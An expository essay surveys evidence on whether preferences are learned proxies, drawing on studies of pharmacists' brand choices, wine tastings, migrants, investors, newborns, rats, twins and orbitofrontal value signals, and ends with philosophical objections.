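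The difference was still about 14 points among shoppers who were not currently employed, so the free samples or staff discounts that pharmacists may get probably don't explain it. Knowledge seems to explain most of it. Among shoppers who named every ingredient correctly and fully agreed that store brands are just as safe, being a pharmacist or physician made a difference of only 3 points, which was not statistically significant. These well-informed shoppers still bought national brands for 13 per cent of their pills. Some of those purchases could have happened because store brands were out of stock, and some because shoppers still liked the national brand despite what they knew.

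Expertise mattered mostly within the expert's own field. Health workers were no more likely than other people to buy store-brand salt, sugar or baking soda. Chefs were 12 percentage points more likely to do so, although they also bought more store-brand headache pills. Across 241 kinds of food and drink, being a chef reduced the chance of buying a national brand by only 2 per cent on average. National-brand cereals may really taste different, or chefs may like familiar brands as much as other people do. Among health products, knowledge made less difference for eye care than for medicines, and some professionals recommend national brands of contact lens solution because of quality concerns. Experts therefore seem to ignore the brand name mainly where they learn little from it, as the precision-weighting model implies.

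These pharmacists chose their profession, and people who choose it may never have cared much about brands. Bronnenberg and colleagues found that health workers choose much the same active ingredients and forms of pill as other shoppers, which makes a large difference in tastes less likely but doesn't rule it out. The study also compares different people, so it doesn't show anyone coming to rely less on a proxy. The researchers cite an earlier experiment by Cox, Coney and Ruppe that came closer to testing this, in which telling consumers that the ingredients were similar had no discernible effect on their choices. A cached value would explain that result, but so would doubt about whether the information was true.

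### What a price does to a glass of wine

Shoppers also use price as a cue, often with good reason. Tellis and Wernerfelt reviewed 1,200 product markets and found that more expensive products were better in most of them, though the strength of the link varied widely. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) tested whether people enjoy expensive wines more than cheap ones when they don't know the prices.

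At 17 tastings in the United States, 506 volunteers gave more than 6,000 ratings to 523 wines that cost between $1.65 and $150 a bottle. Neither the taster nor the person pouring knew anything about a wine except its colour. Tasters rated each wine as bad, okay, good or great before discussing it. About 12 per cent of the tasters had some training, such as a sommelier course.

Untrained tasters liked expensive wines slightly less than cheaper ones. Goldstein and colleagues estimate that if one wine cost ten times as much as another, untrained tasters would rate it 4 points lower on a 100-point scale, while trained tasters would rate it 7 points higher. The difference between the groups is statistically clear, but the evidence that trained tasters prefer expensive wine is weaker (p = 0.095). Price and training together explained only about 0.5% of the variation in ratings.

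Many people can hardly tell wine from a good year apart from wine from a bad one. Roman Weil gave tasters three glasses, two of which held the same wine, and asked them to find the odd one out. One wine came from a good year and the other from a bad year, and one cost roughly ten times as much as the other. Tasters chose correctly 41 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Even those who could tell the difference were about as likely to prefer the bad year as the good one.

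The blind tastings measure how useful price is as a cue, not how much people rely on it. Price is almost useless to untrained drinkers and may be somewhat useful to trained ones, but perhaps only because experts help to set prices, as when the critic Robert Parker's ratings raised the price of Bordeaux. The trained tasters were also volunteers who had chosen to study wine. Goldstein and colleagues leave open whether they had acquired their taste or had taken up wine because of an innate ability.

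Even if price is a poor guide, wine drinkers may not learn from experience to ignore it, partly because they usually know the price when they drink. In *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness*, Plassmann and colleagues (2008) scanned people's brains as they tasted wines that they believed were different and sold at different prices. Some were the same wine, presented, for example, at $90 one time and $10 another. People said that it tasted better at the higher price, and activity also rose in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, which many researchers think registers how pleasant an experience is. Price again affected how pleasant people found the taste of identical wines in a later scanning study, *How context alters value* (Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues, 2017).

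People might only be reporting what they think they ought to feel about expensive wine. The scans are some evidence against this, though Marginal Revolution's *Wining about Neuroeconomics* (2008) questions what they add to asking people which wine they like. An experiment on beer gives more direct evidence. Lee and colleagues told some people that their beer contained vinegar before they drank it, and told others after they drank it but before they rated it. Those told before drinking gave lower ratings. If the news had affected only what people were willing to say, its timing should not have mattered.

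So a drinker's feedback on wine may be misleading even if it is quick and clear. Suppose she would rate two wines 5 each in a blind tasting, but knowing that one is expensive adds 2 points to her enjoyment. Under the simple learning rule, her stored value for expensive wine rises towards 7 and her value for cheap wine towards 5. Every glass seems to confirm that the expensive wine is better, and only a blind tasting could show her that the difference comes from knowing the price.

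It is less obvious that a wine drinker who relies on price is making a mistake. Shiv, one of Plassmann's co-authors, told Stanford News (2008) that price changes people's experience of a product and therefore what they get out of consuming it. If her target is an enjoyable evening, a high price is a good cue to it. She is wrong only if her target is the taste of the wine itself. The same problem affects the pharmacist study. Bronnenberg and colleagues assume that knowledge doesn't change how much good a pill does, but they note that brands of medicine have placebo effects. A shopper who believes in Bayer may get more relief from it, and could be worse off if a pharmacist corrected her.

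### Migrants and their old brands

Migrants can help show whether early experience affects preferences, because the brands they grew up with may differ from those their local shops now promote. For someone who has always lived in one place, these are usually the same. According to Highbrow Magazine's *The Power of Brands, Conscious and Unconscious*, Folgers coffee began in San Francisco and sells best in the cities it reached first, while Maxwell House began in Nashville and does better in the east. A person who moves from a Maxwell House city to a Folgers city has the same shops, prices and advertising as her new neighbours. If she still buys more Maxwell House than they do, her earlier experience is probably the reason.

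In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2010) compared the purchases of people who had moved. They identified these people from a 2008 survey of Nielsen's households, which 80,077 people answered. They concluded that brand preferences explain 40 per cent of the geographic variation in market shares. The other 60 per cent would then come from present differences between places, such as prices and what the shops stock.

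The split also implies how quickly a migrant should adapt. Suppose a brand has 60 per cent of the market where she grew up and 20 per cent where she now lives. If the average split applied to this brand, its share of her purchases would drop from 60 to 36 per cent as soon as she arrived, because her surroundings account for 60 per cent of the 40-point gap. The remaining 16 points would disappear only as her preferences changed, which should happen slowly, since Bronnenberg and colleagues found brand preferences to be highly persistent. They suggest that this persistence can explain why the first brand to enter a market often keeps its lead.

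High persistence fits the prediction about early experience, but preferences change more slowly than the simple rule might suggest. With a learning rate of 0.2, ten jars of Folgers should close nine tenths of the gap between how good a newcomer expects it to be and how good it is. The rule can still explain persistence if she rarely buys Folgers, since she then has little chance to find out how good it is, like the shopper who buys only red tomatoes.

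Persistence could have other causes. Bronnenberg and colleagues list habit, learning about quality, advertising and the influence of other people as possible sources of brand preferences. A migrant may buy Maxwell House because her parents drank it, or because she remembers the advertisements. Migrants also choose whether and where to move. If they tend to choose places whose residents already share their tastes, comparing them with the people they left behind will exaggerate how much they adapt on arrival.

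### Living through good and bad returns

People can't choose when they are born the way they can choose where to live. Malmendier and Nagel (2009) used this in *Depression Babies* to test the common belief that the generation that lived through the Great Depression avoided financial risk ever after. They took households' investments from the Survey of Consumer Finances, an American survey, and calculated the returns each household had experienced as a weighted average of market returns over the household's lifetime.

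Suppose, for simplicity, that every year has the same weight, and that stocks return 10 per cent a year for twenty years and then lose 2 per cent a year for ten. Two people who can buy the same stocks today at the same price may then have experienced different average returns: 6 per cent for someone who lived through all thirty years, and −2 per cent for someone who lived through only the last ten.

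People who had experienced low stock returns were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own stocks, and those who did own stocks invested a smaller share of their money in them. The later version of *Depression Babies*, which uses surveys from 1960 to 2007, adjusts for age, year and other household characteristics. Age alone could not explain the pattern, because young people behaved differently in different decades. Relatively few young households owned stocks in the early 1980s, after the poor returns of the 1970s, but relatively many did in the late 1990s, after years of high returns.

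Recent returns had the strongest effect, but returns from early in life still mattered several decades later. If a learner updated once a year at a rate of 0.2, a return from thirty years earlier would make up only about 0.025 per cent of her estimate. For early returns to matter more, she would need a much lower rate, or one that fell as she gained experience. A rate of 1/n in year n, for instance, would give every year equal weight.

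These results show that experience has a lasting effect on choices, but they don't show that it changes how much people like risk. People who had experienced low stock returns were also more pessimistic about future returns, which would be reason enough to avoid stocks. Similarly, people who had experienced low bond returns were less likely to own bonds. This looks more like learning about each kind of investment than a general dislike of risk. An experimenter could show two generations the same long record of returns and ask what they now expect. If their expectations converged but the older group still took fewer risks, a difference in beliefs would no longer explain it.

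The measure also uses the market's returns, not each household's own gains and losses. Someone who never owned a stock still counts as having experienced the crash of 1929, although she may only have read about it or seen what it did to her parents. Generations also differ in more than the market returns they lived through. People who grew up in the 1930s, for example, may have seen more unemployment, which could have made them cautious regardless of how stocks performed.

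### Fixed tastes and changing skills

A well-known economic theory can account for most of this evidence without assuming that tastes change. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar among people. In their theory, people combine goods with time, skill and knowledge to produce what they ultimately want, such as the appreciation of music. Experience changes how much of this they get from a good, and therefore how much it costs them to produce.

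Suppose a listener values her time at $20 an hour. As a novice, she gets 2 units of appreciation from an hour of music, so each unit costs her $10. After years of listening she gets 4 units from an hour, so each costs $5. She now consumes more appreciation because it has become cheaper, just as she might buy more tomatoes if their price fell. Stigler and Becker call the ability she has built up "consumption capital".

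Stigler and Becker's theory, like the strong version of the learned-proxy account, treats the goods people choose as means to further ends. But on the learned-proxy account, experience changes how much people like a feature, while on Stigler and Becker's it changes only what people know and can do.

Pharmacists' choices are consistent with this theory. Stigler and Becker argue that advertising works by making people believe, rightly or wrongly, that they get more from a product. A pharmacist and a loyal Bayer buyer may want pain relief equally and differ only in what they believe about the pill.

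To explain habits, Stigler and Becker point out that making a decision takes effort. They consider a shopper who compares suppliers and then keeps returning to the best one, although its price creeps up relative to the alternatives. The best number of purchases to make before comparing again is

r = √(2C / δp)

where C is the cost of comparing, p is the price she finds and δ is how fast the price creeps up with each purchase. If comparing costs her $5 in time and trouble, a jar of coffee costs $10 and its price creeps up by 1 per cent each time, she should compare suppliers once every ten jars. By similar reasoning, a migrant may keep buying Maxwell House because trying other brands is not worth the trouble. Older people should adapt least to a lasting change, because they have fewer years left in which to benefit from learning something new.

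Mises Daily objects that Stigler and Becker rule out changes in taste by definition, because they call each one a change in consumption capital. Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis cannot be proved directly and ask economists to judge it by how much it helps to explain. The strong version of the learned-proxy account faces a similar objection, since its defenders can always propose another target.

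Some observations could still separate the two explanations. An experimenter could give a migrant her old coffee and the local one in unmarked cups. If she still prefers the old one, she may have become better at appreciating its flavour, as Stigler and Becker would expect. If her preference disappears without the label, that skill can't explain it. Stigler and Becker could reply that the label gave her a false belief about the coffee. The experimenter would then have to convince her that two differently labelled jars held the same coffee. A false belief should stop affecting her choice at once, whereas a cached value for the label should fade only as she drank more from both jars.

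How long a migrant expects to stay could also matter. Stigler and Becker argue that acquiring new knowledge or skills for a temporary change is generally not worthwhile. If two migrants have the same past, the one who plans to leave within a year should therefore make less effort to find out which local brands are good. Under the simple rule, a jar of Folgers should change both migrants' stored values by the same amount, whatever their plans.

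Drug use is harder for the simple rule to explain. In Stigler and Becker's theory, taking heroin reduces the euphoria a person gets from later doses. If she wants euphoria badly enough, she will take more to make up for this, even as she enjoys it less. The simple rule predicts the opposite, because a smaller reward lowers the stored value of heroin and should make her less inclined to take it.

The wine tastings fit their theory less well, at least if training increases what people get from any wine. Goldstein and colleagues estimated that trained tasters gave lower ratings than untrained ones to wines that cost less than about $26. For a $10 bottle, the predicted ratings on the four-point scale were 2.10 from trained tasters and 2.23 from untrained ones. Trained tasters may be harsher judges, or their skill may help them enjoy only certain wines. Assigning people to wine courses at random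 would rule out the possibility that those who choose to train already differ from those who don't. Testing them both blind and with prices visible would then show whether they had learned to enjoy something in the expensive wines or only to like the price, since a preference based on price would disappear in the blind tastings.

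## Evidence from infants, animals and the brain

Adults have spent decades learning about food, money and other people, so their choices rarely show which likings are inborn. Inborn likings are easier to separate from learned ones in newborns, who have had very little time to learn, and in laboratory rats, because experimenters can control almost everything they taste. It is less clear how much findings from either group apply to adult preferences.

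### Newborns and taste

Diana Rosenstein and Harriet Oster (1988) filmed 12 two-hour-old babies tasting sweet, salty, sour and bitter solutions, and found that their expressions differed. Newborns typically gape and wrinkle their foreheads at bitter tastes and purse their lips at sour ones, according to *The Influence of Taste Liking on the Consumption of Nutrient Rich and Nutrient Poor Foods* (2019). Sugar makes them smack their lips and stick out their tongues. *The Regulation of Energy Intake in Infancy*, a 2025 review, reports that newborns show more of these signs of liking for sugar water than for plain water or bitter solutions. In infants up to six months old, however, these signs are only 3 to 5 per cent more common with sugar water than with plain water. A 24 per cent sugar solution also reduces babies' pain during procedures such as immunizations.

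Babies react less strongly to salt. Between one and four days old, they look indifferent to water with 4.3 grams of salt per 100 millilitres, which is saltier than the sea. *Infants' and Children's Salt Taste Perception and Liking* (2017) suggests they may not be able to taste salt yet, but notes that a baby's facial expressions and sucking don't clearly show whether it likes a taste or only detects it.

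Babies seem unlikely to have learned to like sweetness before birth. Flavours from the mother's diet do reach the womb, but *Are There Sensitive Periods for Food Acceptance in Infancy?* (2017) notes that they vary widely between mothers. A fetus also gets most of its food through the umbilical cord, whatever it swallows, so it has little chance to learn that sweet things are nourishing.

The usual explanation is evolutionary. *Early Eating Behaviours and Food Acceptance Revisited* (2016) points out that sweet foods tend to be good sources of energy and that bitter plants are often poisonous. On this explanation, sweetness is an evolved proxy of the kind Samuelson and Swinkels modelled, so a newborn's liking for it is evidence only against the claim that people learn all their preferences during their own lives. Two-hour-old babies already prefer sugar to quinine, and a defender of that claim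 would have to identify the rewards that taught them to.

A baby who gapes at a bitter drop is showing an inborn reaction but isn't yet comparing options. Such reactions don't determine what an adult will like, since many adults drink black coffee and bitter beer. *Are There Sensitive Periods for Food Acceptance in Infancy?* says that people learn all their taste preferences except the liking for sweetness and the dislike of bitterness. This is probably too strong. Some people, known as supertasters, are unusually sensitive to bitterness and tend to like broccoli less, and genes may also affect how people respond to the earthy taste of beetroot. So two children who eat the same meals may not find them equally rewarding, and could learn different preferences as a result. None of this is evidence about more complex preferences, such as those for careers or friends.

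### A cue for disgusting salt

Newborns show that some likings come before learning. An experiment on rats shows that a learned cue can become attractive without any rewarding experience of what it predicts. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, taught 12 rats that a metal lever predicted a horrible taste. Each time the lever slid out of the wall and a sound played, a tube squirted a 9 per cent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall came with a different sound and a squirt of sugar solution, and a third lever predicted nothing. Pressing the levers made no difference to what the rats received.

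The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. When the salt lever appeared, they turned away, and some pressed themselves against the far wall. After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with drugs that imitate the body's signals of sodium deficiency, a state these rats had never been in. The next day, the researchers presented the levers again without any squirts of sugar or salt.

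The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared. They sniffed, grasped and nibbled it within a few seconds, and pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any previous day. More than 80 per cent of them made the licking movements that rats make when they taste something they like. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever and the third lever didn't change. They didn't taste the strong salt again until later that day, when they reacted as though it was pleasant. A few days later, when their sodium levels had recovered, they were much less attracted to the lever, although they had not tasted the 9 per cent solution since the day of the test.

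#### Why a stored value is not enough

The simple learning rule predicts instead that the rat will keep away from the lever. If each squirt of salt has a value of −10 and the learning rate is 0.2, the lever's stored value will be almost exactly −10 after 50 squirts. It will still be −10 when the lever next appears, because the rat has had no new outcome to learn from. Even if salt is now worth +10, the stored value will rise only to −6 after the first new taste and won't become positive until the fourth.

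Multiplying the stored value by the strength of the rat's need wouldn't help either, because a negative number would only become more negative. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, proposed a model that can add to it instead. Leaving out later rewards, the value of a cue is:

current value = r + log κ

Here r is the value learned in the past, and κ (kappa) represents the current state of the body and brain. During training κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the rat acts on what it has learned. If r is −3 and a lack of sodium raises log κ to 5, the lever's value becomes 2 and the rat approaches.

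Dayan and Berridge (2014) acknowledge in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that this formula describes the reversal but doesn't explain how the brain produces it. The extra 5 points must go to the salt lever alone, but the rat couldn't tell from a stored number whether it came from salt, sugar or an electric shock. They conclude that the rat must have learned which taste the lever predicts, as well as how good or bad that taste was.

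A defender of the learned-proxy account therefore has to add two things to the simple rule: a memory that links the lever to saltiness itself, and a way for the body's present needs, even needs the animal has never had before, to set the value of saltiness. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) models the second with a function that measures how far the body is from its proper balance, so the same taste can be rewarding or not depending on the animal's state. With both additions, the rat learns the link between lever and salt, but the rule that salt is good when sodium is low comes from evolution.

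The additions make the account more plausible but also change it. The rats had experienced only bad outcomes with the lever, so their attraction to it was not left over from good ones. They also were not recalling that salt is pleasant when needed. Dayan and Berridge say that nobody has yet fully explained how the brain calculates such a value.

#### From rats to people

Rats may have brain mechanisms specific to salt. In an earlier experiment by Wirsig and Grill, rats whose cerebral cortex had been removed still changed their response to something they had learned about when they needed salt, so the change doesn't require much of what people use for reasoning. Robinson and Berridge also note that rats that had learned an action that produced salt, rather than a cue like the lever, often didn't use it in their first sodium deficiency until they had tasted salt again. The lever experiment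 would be hard to repeat with adult humans, who have been hungry and thirsty many times and already know what food and water are like in those states.

Robinson and Berridge think their result helps explain addiction. If a change in the brain can make a rat want something it has only ever found disgusting, drugs might produce cravings much stronger than the pleasure a person remembers. That would explain how a heroin user can take more while enjoying it less, which the simple rule could not. But they didn't give the rats any addictive drugs in this experiment, so the link to human addiction remains a suggestion.

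### When a reward loses its value

The salt-deprived rats responded immediately to a change in their needs, unlike the rat in Greene's example, which went back to pressing a lever for food it no longer wanted. Researchers use the term "outcome devaluation" for making a reward unattractive. They then test the animal without giving it any food, because otherwise it could learn from each unpleasant mouthful that pressing the lever is no longer worthwhile.

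Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. He then made some of them ill after they ate the pellets, which gave them an aversion to sugar. Among rats that had earned 100 pellets, those with the aversion now pressed less than those without it, but among rats that had earned 500, those with the aversion pressed about as much as the others.

The briefly trained rats seem to have known what the lever produced and whether they wanted it, while the overtrained rats acted as if they were using a cached value. If shoppers are similar, someone who has bought red tomatoes for a month might switch as soon as she hears they have become bland, but someone who has bought them for twenty years might not.

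Dayan and Berridge suggest another explanation, which they call defocusing. After long training, an animal may expect something general, such as tasty food, rather than the particular food that made it ill. It would then still be working for a goal, but an outdated one. They add that information from elsewhere could distinguish the two explanations. A person who smells cooking in a London street may want the food without knowing what it is. If she reads that London street food is unhygienic, the smell may lose its appeal, which wouldn't happen if she were relying only on a stored value.

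Alternatively, an overtrained rat may no longer evaluate anything. Psychologists often define a habit as a direct link between a situation and a response, such as seeing the lever and pressing it. On this view, the rat's pressing isn't evidence that it still prefers sugar, just as driving toward the office out of habit on a Saturday isn't evidence that the driver wants to go to work.

#### Attempts to produce habits in people

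Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues appeared to find the same effect in people in 2009. Participants pressed buttons to earn snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack afterwards, but those who had trained for three days did not.

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts to show that longer training makes people less sensitive to a change in the value of an outcome. Two were attempts to replicate Tricomi's experiment, and the other three used tasks in which people learned to avoid something unpleasant or to earn rewards. Two other groups also failed to replicate Tricomi's finding.

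*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) reports that longer training did make participants less sensitive to devaluation when they trained on a phone game during their ordinary lives. However, the most engaged participants were more likely than the others to stop when the game's rewards lost their value, even though they had trained more and earned more. If repetition alone produced habits, these participants should have had the strongest ones.

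A second test reverses the link between action and reward, so that responding now prevents the reward. People acting from habit should keep responding anyway. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) explain this logic in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*.

People may still have habits despite these failures, since a few days of button pressing is very little compared with years of buying the same coffee, and participants in an experiment may pay closer attention than shoppers do. But the failures make it risky to assume that an adult's lasting preference works like an overtrained rat's lever pressing. The migrants who kept buying their old brands might have been acting on a cached value, or they might have remembered the coffee and still wanted it.

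### Twins who rate faces

Adults disagree considerably about which faces are attractive, and twins can help show how much of this disagreement comes from experience. In *Individual aesthetic preferences for faces are shaped mostly by environments, not genes*, Germine, Russell and colleagues (2015) first tested more than 35,000 volunteers online, then asked 547 pairs of identical twins and 214 pairs of same-sex non-identical twins to rate 200 faces. Medical News Today reports that, after an adjustment for how inconsistent each person was, two people picked at random agreed on average on about 48 per cent of their preferences.

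Identical twins share nearly all their genes, and non-identical twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, any extra resemblance between identical twins should come from their genes. A simple estimate is:

share of the variation due to genes = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for non-identical twins)

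If the correlations were 0.30 for identical twins and 0.15 for fraternal twins, genes would account for 30 per cent of the variation. Identical twins share both their genes and their family, so the remaining 70 per cent must come from their separate experiences or from measurement error.

Germine and colleagues found that most of the variation in individual taste in faces came from the environment, and mainly from experiences that twins in the same family did not share. This fits the learned-proxy account. Someone whose kind teachers had round faces might come to like round faces, while her twin, in another class, might not. But the study didn't measure these experiences. The same differences in taste could come from seeing certain faces more often, without any reward, or from friends' opinions or pictures in magazines.

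The study also concerns only how people differ. If everyone is born with a liking for symmetrical faces, that liking will not show up as a genetic difference between them. The tastes people share could therefore be inborn or learned from similar experiences.

Later work found a larger role for genes in some respects. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared across visual domains* (2024) confirms that genes have only a small effect on which faces, scenes and abstract images a person prefers, but finds that they substantially affect how typical her taste is and how highly she rates images overall. This makes people's ratings harder to compare, since one person may give higher scores than another because she likes nearly everything more.

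Genes may also influence which experiences people have. *Infants' looking preferences for social versus non-social objects reflect genetic variation* (2023) tracked the eyes of 536 twins aged five months. Genes accounted for about 46 per cent of the variation in how much the babies kept looking at faces rather than other objects. Looking at faces more is not the same as liking them, or as preferring one face to another, but it gives a child more chances to learn about them. Inborn differences in attention could partly explain why people treat some features as cues and ignore others, a question Felin and colleagues raised.

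### Does the brain store value?

Every model that uses a cached value depends on the brain keeping some record of how good an option is. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain normally does this. They define value as a single number for the worth of a particular thing, on a scale that covers apples, money and free time. They accept that the brain can work out such numbers when it has to, but think most choices don't require them.

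Someone choosing between an orange and a car can take the orange if she is thirsty or the car if she has to travel, without calculating what either is worth. Someone choosing a flat could compare the rents first and look at the size only if the rents were similar. Experiments in which people uncover information piece by piece suggest that they do often compare options one feature at a time.

#### What the brain cells show

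Many neuroscientists believe that the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead and just above the eyes, represents value. Some of its cells fire more when an animal sees a better option. Hayden and Niv argue that this could have other causes, because a better option also attracts more attention and prompts more vigorous action. If researchers infer value from choice, anything that influences choice will correlate with value. The same problem affects the wine scans described earlier, which covered part of this area.

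The signals also often depend on the alternatives. In an early study by Tremblay and Schultz, cells responded weakly to an option when it came with something better and strongly when it came with something worse. If the cells encoded value on a common scale, their response to that option should have stayed the same. Some cells in the area fire less for better options, and most show no relation to value. Hayden and Niv suggest that the cells may represent which option is present, such as which juice, rather than how good it is.

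They propose a stricter test. If cells represent amounts of value, two 0.1-millilitre offers of juice that an animal has never seen together should produce about the same activity as a single 0.2-millilitre offer. As far as they knew, nobody had tried this.

#### Learning what to choose

Hayden and Niv think people and animals may instead learn directly what to do. In one such method, called the actor-critic, the critic estimates how good a situation is on average, and the actor stores a tendency to take each action. That tendency rises when the action turns out better than the critic's estimate and falls when it turns out worse.

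Suppose the critic predicts 5 points from a visit to the tomato stall. A red tomato that scores 8 makes the actor more likely to choose red, and a pale one that scores 2 makes it less likely to choose pale. The actor doesn't store either score. In Hayden and Niv's example, four actions produce 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, and the learner may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always takes the third action, which is one of the two best, but its tendencies don't show that the fourth is just as good or that the second is better than the first.

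In a study by Palminteri and colleagues, people learned about one pair of options that sometimes gave rewards and another that sometimes gave punishments. When they later chose between the worse option from the rewarding pair and the better option from the punishing pair, they tended to choose the one from the punishing pair. They had often chosen it before because it was the better of its pair. This preference is hard to explain if people had stored each option's value on a common scale, but it could still come from stored values that they had rescaled within each pair, as in later experiments by Bavard and colleagues.

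#### Evidence for stored value

Other experiments support the traditional view. When monkeys choose between juices, different groups of cells in the orbitofrontal cortex respond to the value of each offer, the juice the monkey chooses and the value of that juice, according to *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020). Electrical stimulation of the area can bias or disrupt the monkeys' choices. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020) makes the strongest claim, that these values help cause the choices. The stimulation results are better evidence than a correlation, but stimulation might also change a choice if the cells represented the identity of the juice or the monkey's tendency to pick it, rather than its value.

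Experiments that disable the orbitofrontal cortex have produced conflicting results. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports no effect from inactivating the medial part. Miller, Botvinick and Brody, in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, accept that the area represents values but argue that these are used for learning. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values or make predictions?*, point out that animals can manage without the area when they have experienced the values directly. They cite a rival view that it represents how a task is structured and uses this to predict outcomes. That view would fit better with the shopper who reasons about ripening than with the one who relies on a cached value.

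For people, the evidence comes mostly from brain scans. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) questions whether people value different things on a common scale, but it describes studies in which activity in the same brain regions rose with amounts of money, the pleasantness of smells and the attractiveness of faces. In one study, activity in part of these regions tracked the rate at which people would exchange money for a look at an attractive face. This would be expected if people used a common scale, but people who have to make such exchanges in a scanner may be working out values they would not otherwise use.

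The learned-proxy account could hold without a common scale of value. A shopper can learn that redder tomatoes taste better without knowing how many hours of free time a good tomato is worth. Direct learning of actions is a bigger problem for the claim that intuitions of value are estimates. If the shopper has stored only a tendency to take red tomatoes, past dinners have shaped her choice, but she has no estimate of how the tomatoes will taste. If someone asked how much more she would pay for a red one, she would have to construct an answer, and it might not match what she chooses, as with Slovic and Lichtenstein's gambles.

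## Arguments that preferences are more than learned proxies

Most critics of the learned-proxy account accept that people learn many of their preferences, but reject the stronger claim that a preference is nothing more than an estimate of some further good. Some of their arguments are about what would count as evidence for that claim, so more experiments alone won't settle them.

### Targets chosen after the fact

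A woman keeps her grandfather's watch, although it stopped years ago. A defender of the strong version might suggest that she keeps it because old watches are worth money. If she still keeps it after a jeweller tells her it is worthless, the defender might suggest that it raises her standing in the family, or, if she has no living relatives, that it comforts her. Each suggestion is sensible, but if the defender can always make another, nothing she does with the watch could count against the claim.

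If defenders of the proxy view have enough possible targets to choose from, at least one will probably seem to explain a liking by luck. Suppose there are 20 targets, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of seeming to explain a liking it has nothing to do with. The chance that at least one seems to explain it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

Earlier psychologists made the mistake of tracing very different motives back to a few basic ones. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), Gordon Allport complained that his colleagues explained a concert artist's devotion to music by an instinct for self-assertion, a need for sensation or a repressed sexual wish. William McDougall's theory used the same parental instinct to explain a mother's care for her children, an old philanthropist's kindness and a collector's enthusiasm for bric-a-brac. Other theorists listed different basic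 motives, and Allport thought the lists differed so much because human motives are far more varied than any list allowed.

Economists also describe very different choices in terms of utility, but according to *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, many of them treat it only as a convenient summary of what a person chooses, which works only if her choices are consistent. The strong version of the proxy view is supposed to explain her choices as well as summarize them, yet it rules out fewer patterns of choice, since a defender can attribute any inconsistency to two proxies for different targets.

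The best reply is to name the target, and a way to measure it, before looking at the choices. Researchers did roughly this in the study of pharmacists, with pain relief as the target. The claim that the woman keeps the watch for its resale value is also testable, and the jeweller's news refutes it. But this reply works for only one preference at a time, so researchers would have to do the same for friendship, honesty and the love of music before anyone could say that all preferences are proxies.

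A defender of the view that preferences are learned proxies could choose reproductive success, which biologists can measure, as the target of everyone's preferences. But many people want contraception, which reduces reproductive success. The defender would have to call this desire a proxy that has stopped working, and could say the same about any desire that doesn't lead to more children.

### Where the chain of targets ends

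The shopper likes redness because red tomatoes taste good. Taste may itself be only a proxy for something like nourishment, and nourishment a proxy for something else. This chain could go on forever, loop back or end in something she values for its own sake. An endless chain never explains why anything in it is worth wanting. Neither does a loop, as when someone works only to buy food and eats only to be able to work. If the chain ends, at least one of her evaluations is not a proxy.

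Natural selection can favour a liking for sweetness without anyone valuing reproductive success, so a defender of the proxy view might end the chain of proxies there. Selection explains where the liking came from, but a person tasting something sweet is not estimating how many descendants she will have.

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment, think people treat feelings of reward as evidence about their own values, just as they treat what they see as evidence about the world. People often say they thought they wanted something but didn't care for it once they got it. They seem to be correcting a belief about themselves.

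Their example is a diner who tries escamoles for the first time. She enjoys the taste, so she concludes that escamoles are good. Then she learns that they are ant larvae, and disgust lowers her opinion of them. When she hears that they are healthy, her opinion rises because she already values health, even though she has felt no new pleasure. Finally, she reflects that she would feel disgust at any insect in her mouth, so her disgust is weak evidence of whether escamoles are worth eating.

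In that last step she explains the feeling away. Suppose that at first she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that escamoles conflict with her values and, independently, a 50 per cent chance that she has an inborn aversion to insects. Either would certainly make her feel disgust, and nothing else would. The chance of feeling disgust is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.5, or 65 per cent. Once she feels it, the chance that escamoles conflict with her values rises to 0.30/0.65, or 46 per cent. If she then learns that she has the aversion, it falls back to 30 per cent, because the aversion would have produced the disgust whether or not escamoles conflict with her values.

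The simple learning rule has no step for judging whether a taste is reliable evidence about the food. If a shopper has a cold and a good tomato tastes of nothing, the rule lowers her stored value for redness. A shopper who treated taste as evidence would blame the cold and keep her opinion of red tomatoes. People can presumably do this sometimes, but the food aversions of chemotherapy patients show that they can't always.

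Critics also doubt that a disappointed diner has learned anything about her values, since she may only have learned what escamoles taste like. Likewise, a woman who no longer cares about something that seemed all-important at fifteen may have changed rather than discovered what she valued all along.

Wentworth and Lorell claim only that people reason as if they had values to discover. They compare these values to an apple that exists only in a computer-generated video. A viewer can still learn about the apple and predict that a spot on its skin will be there in the next scene. But the evidence may fit several sets of values equally well. A woman who gets no pleasure from singing while she is ill could decide that the illness is distorting her feelings or that she values singing only when she is healthy, and no later feeling would show which is right.

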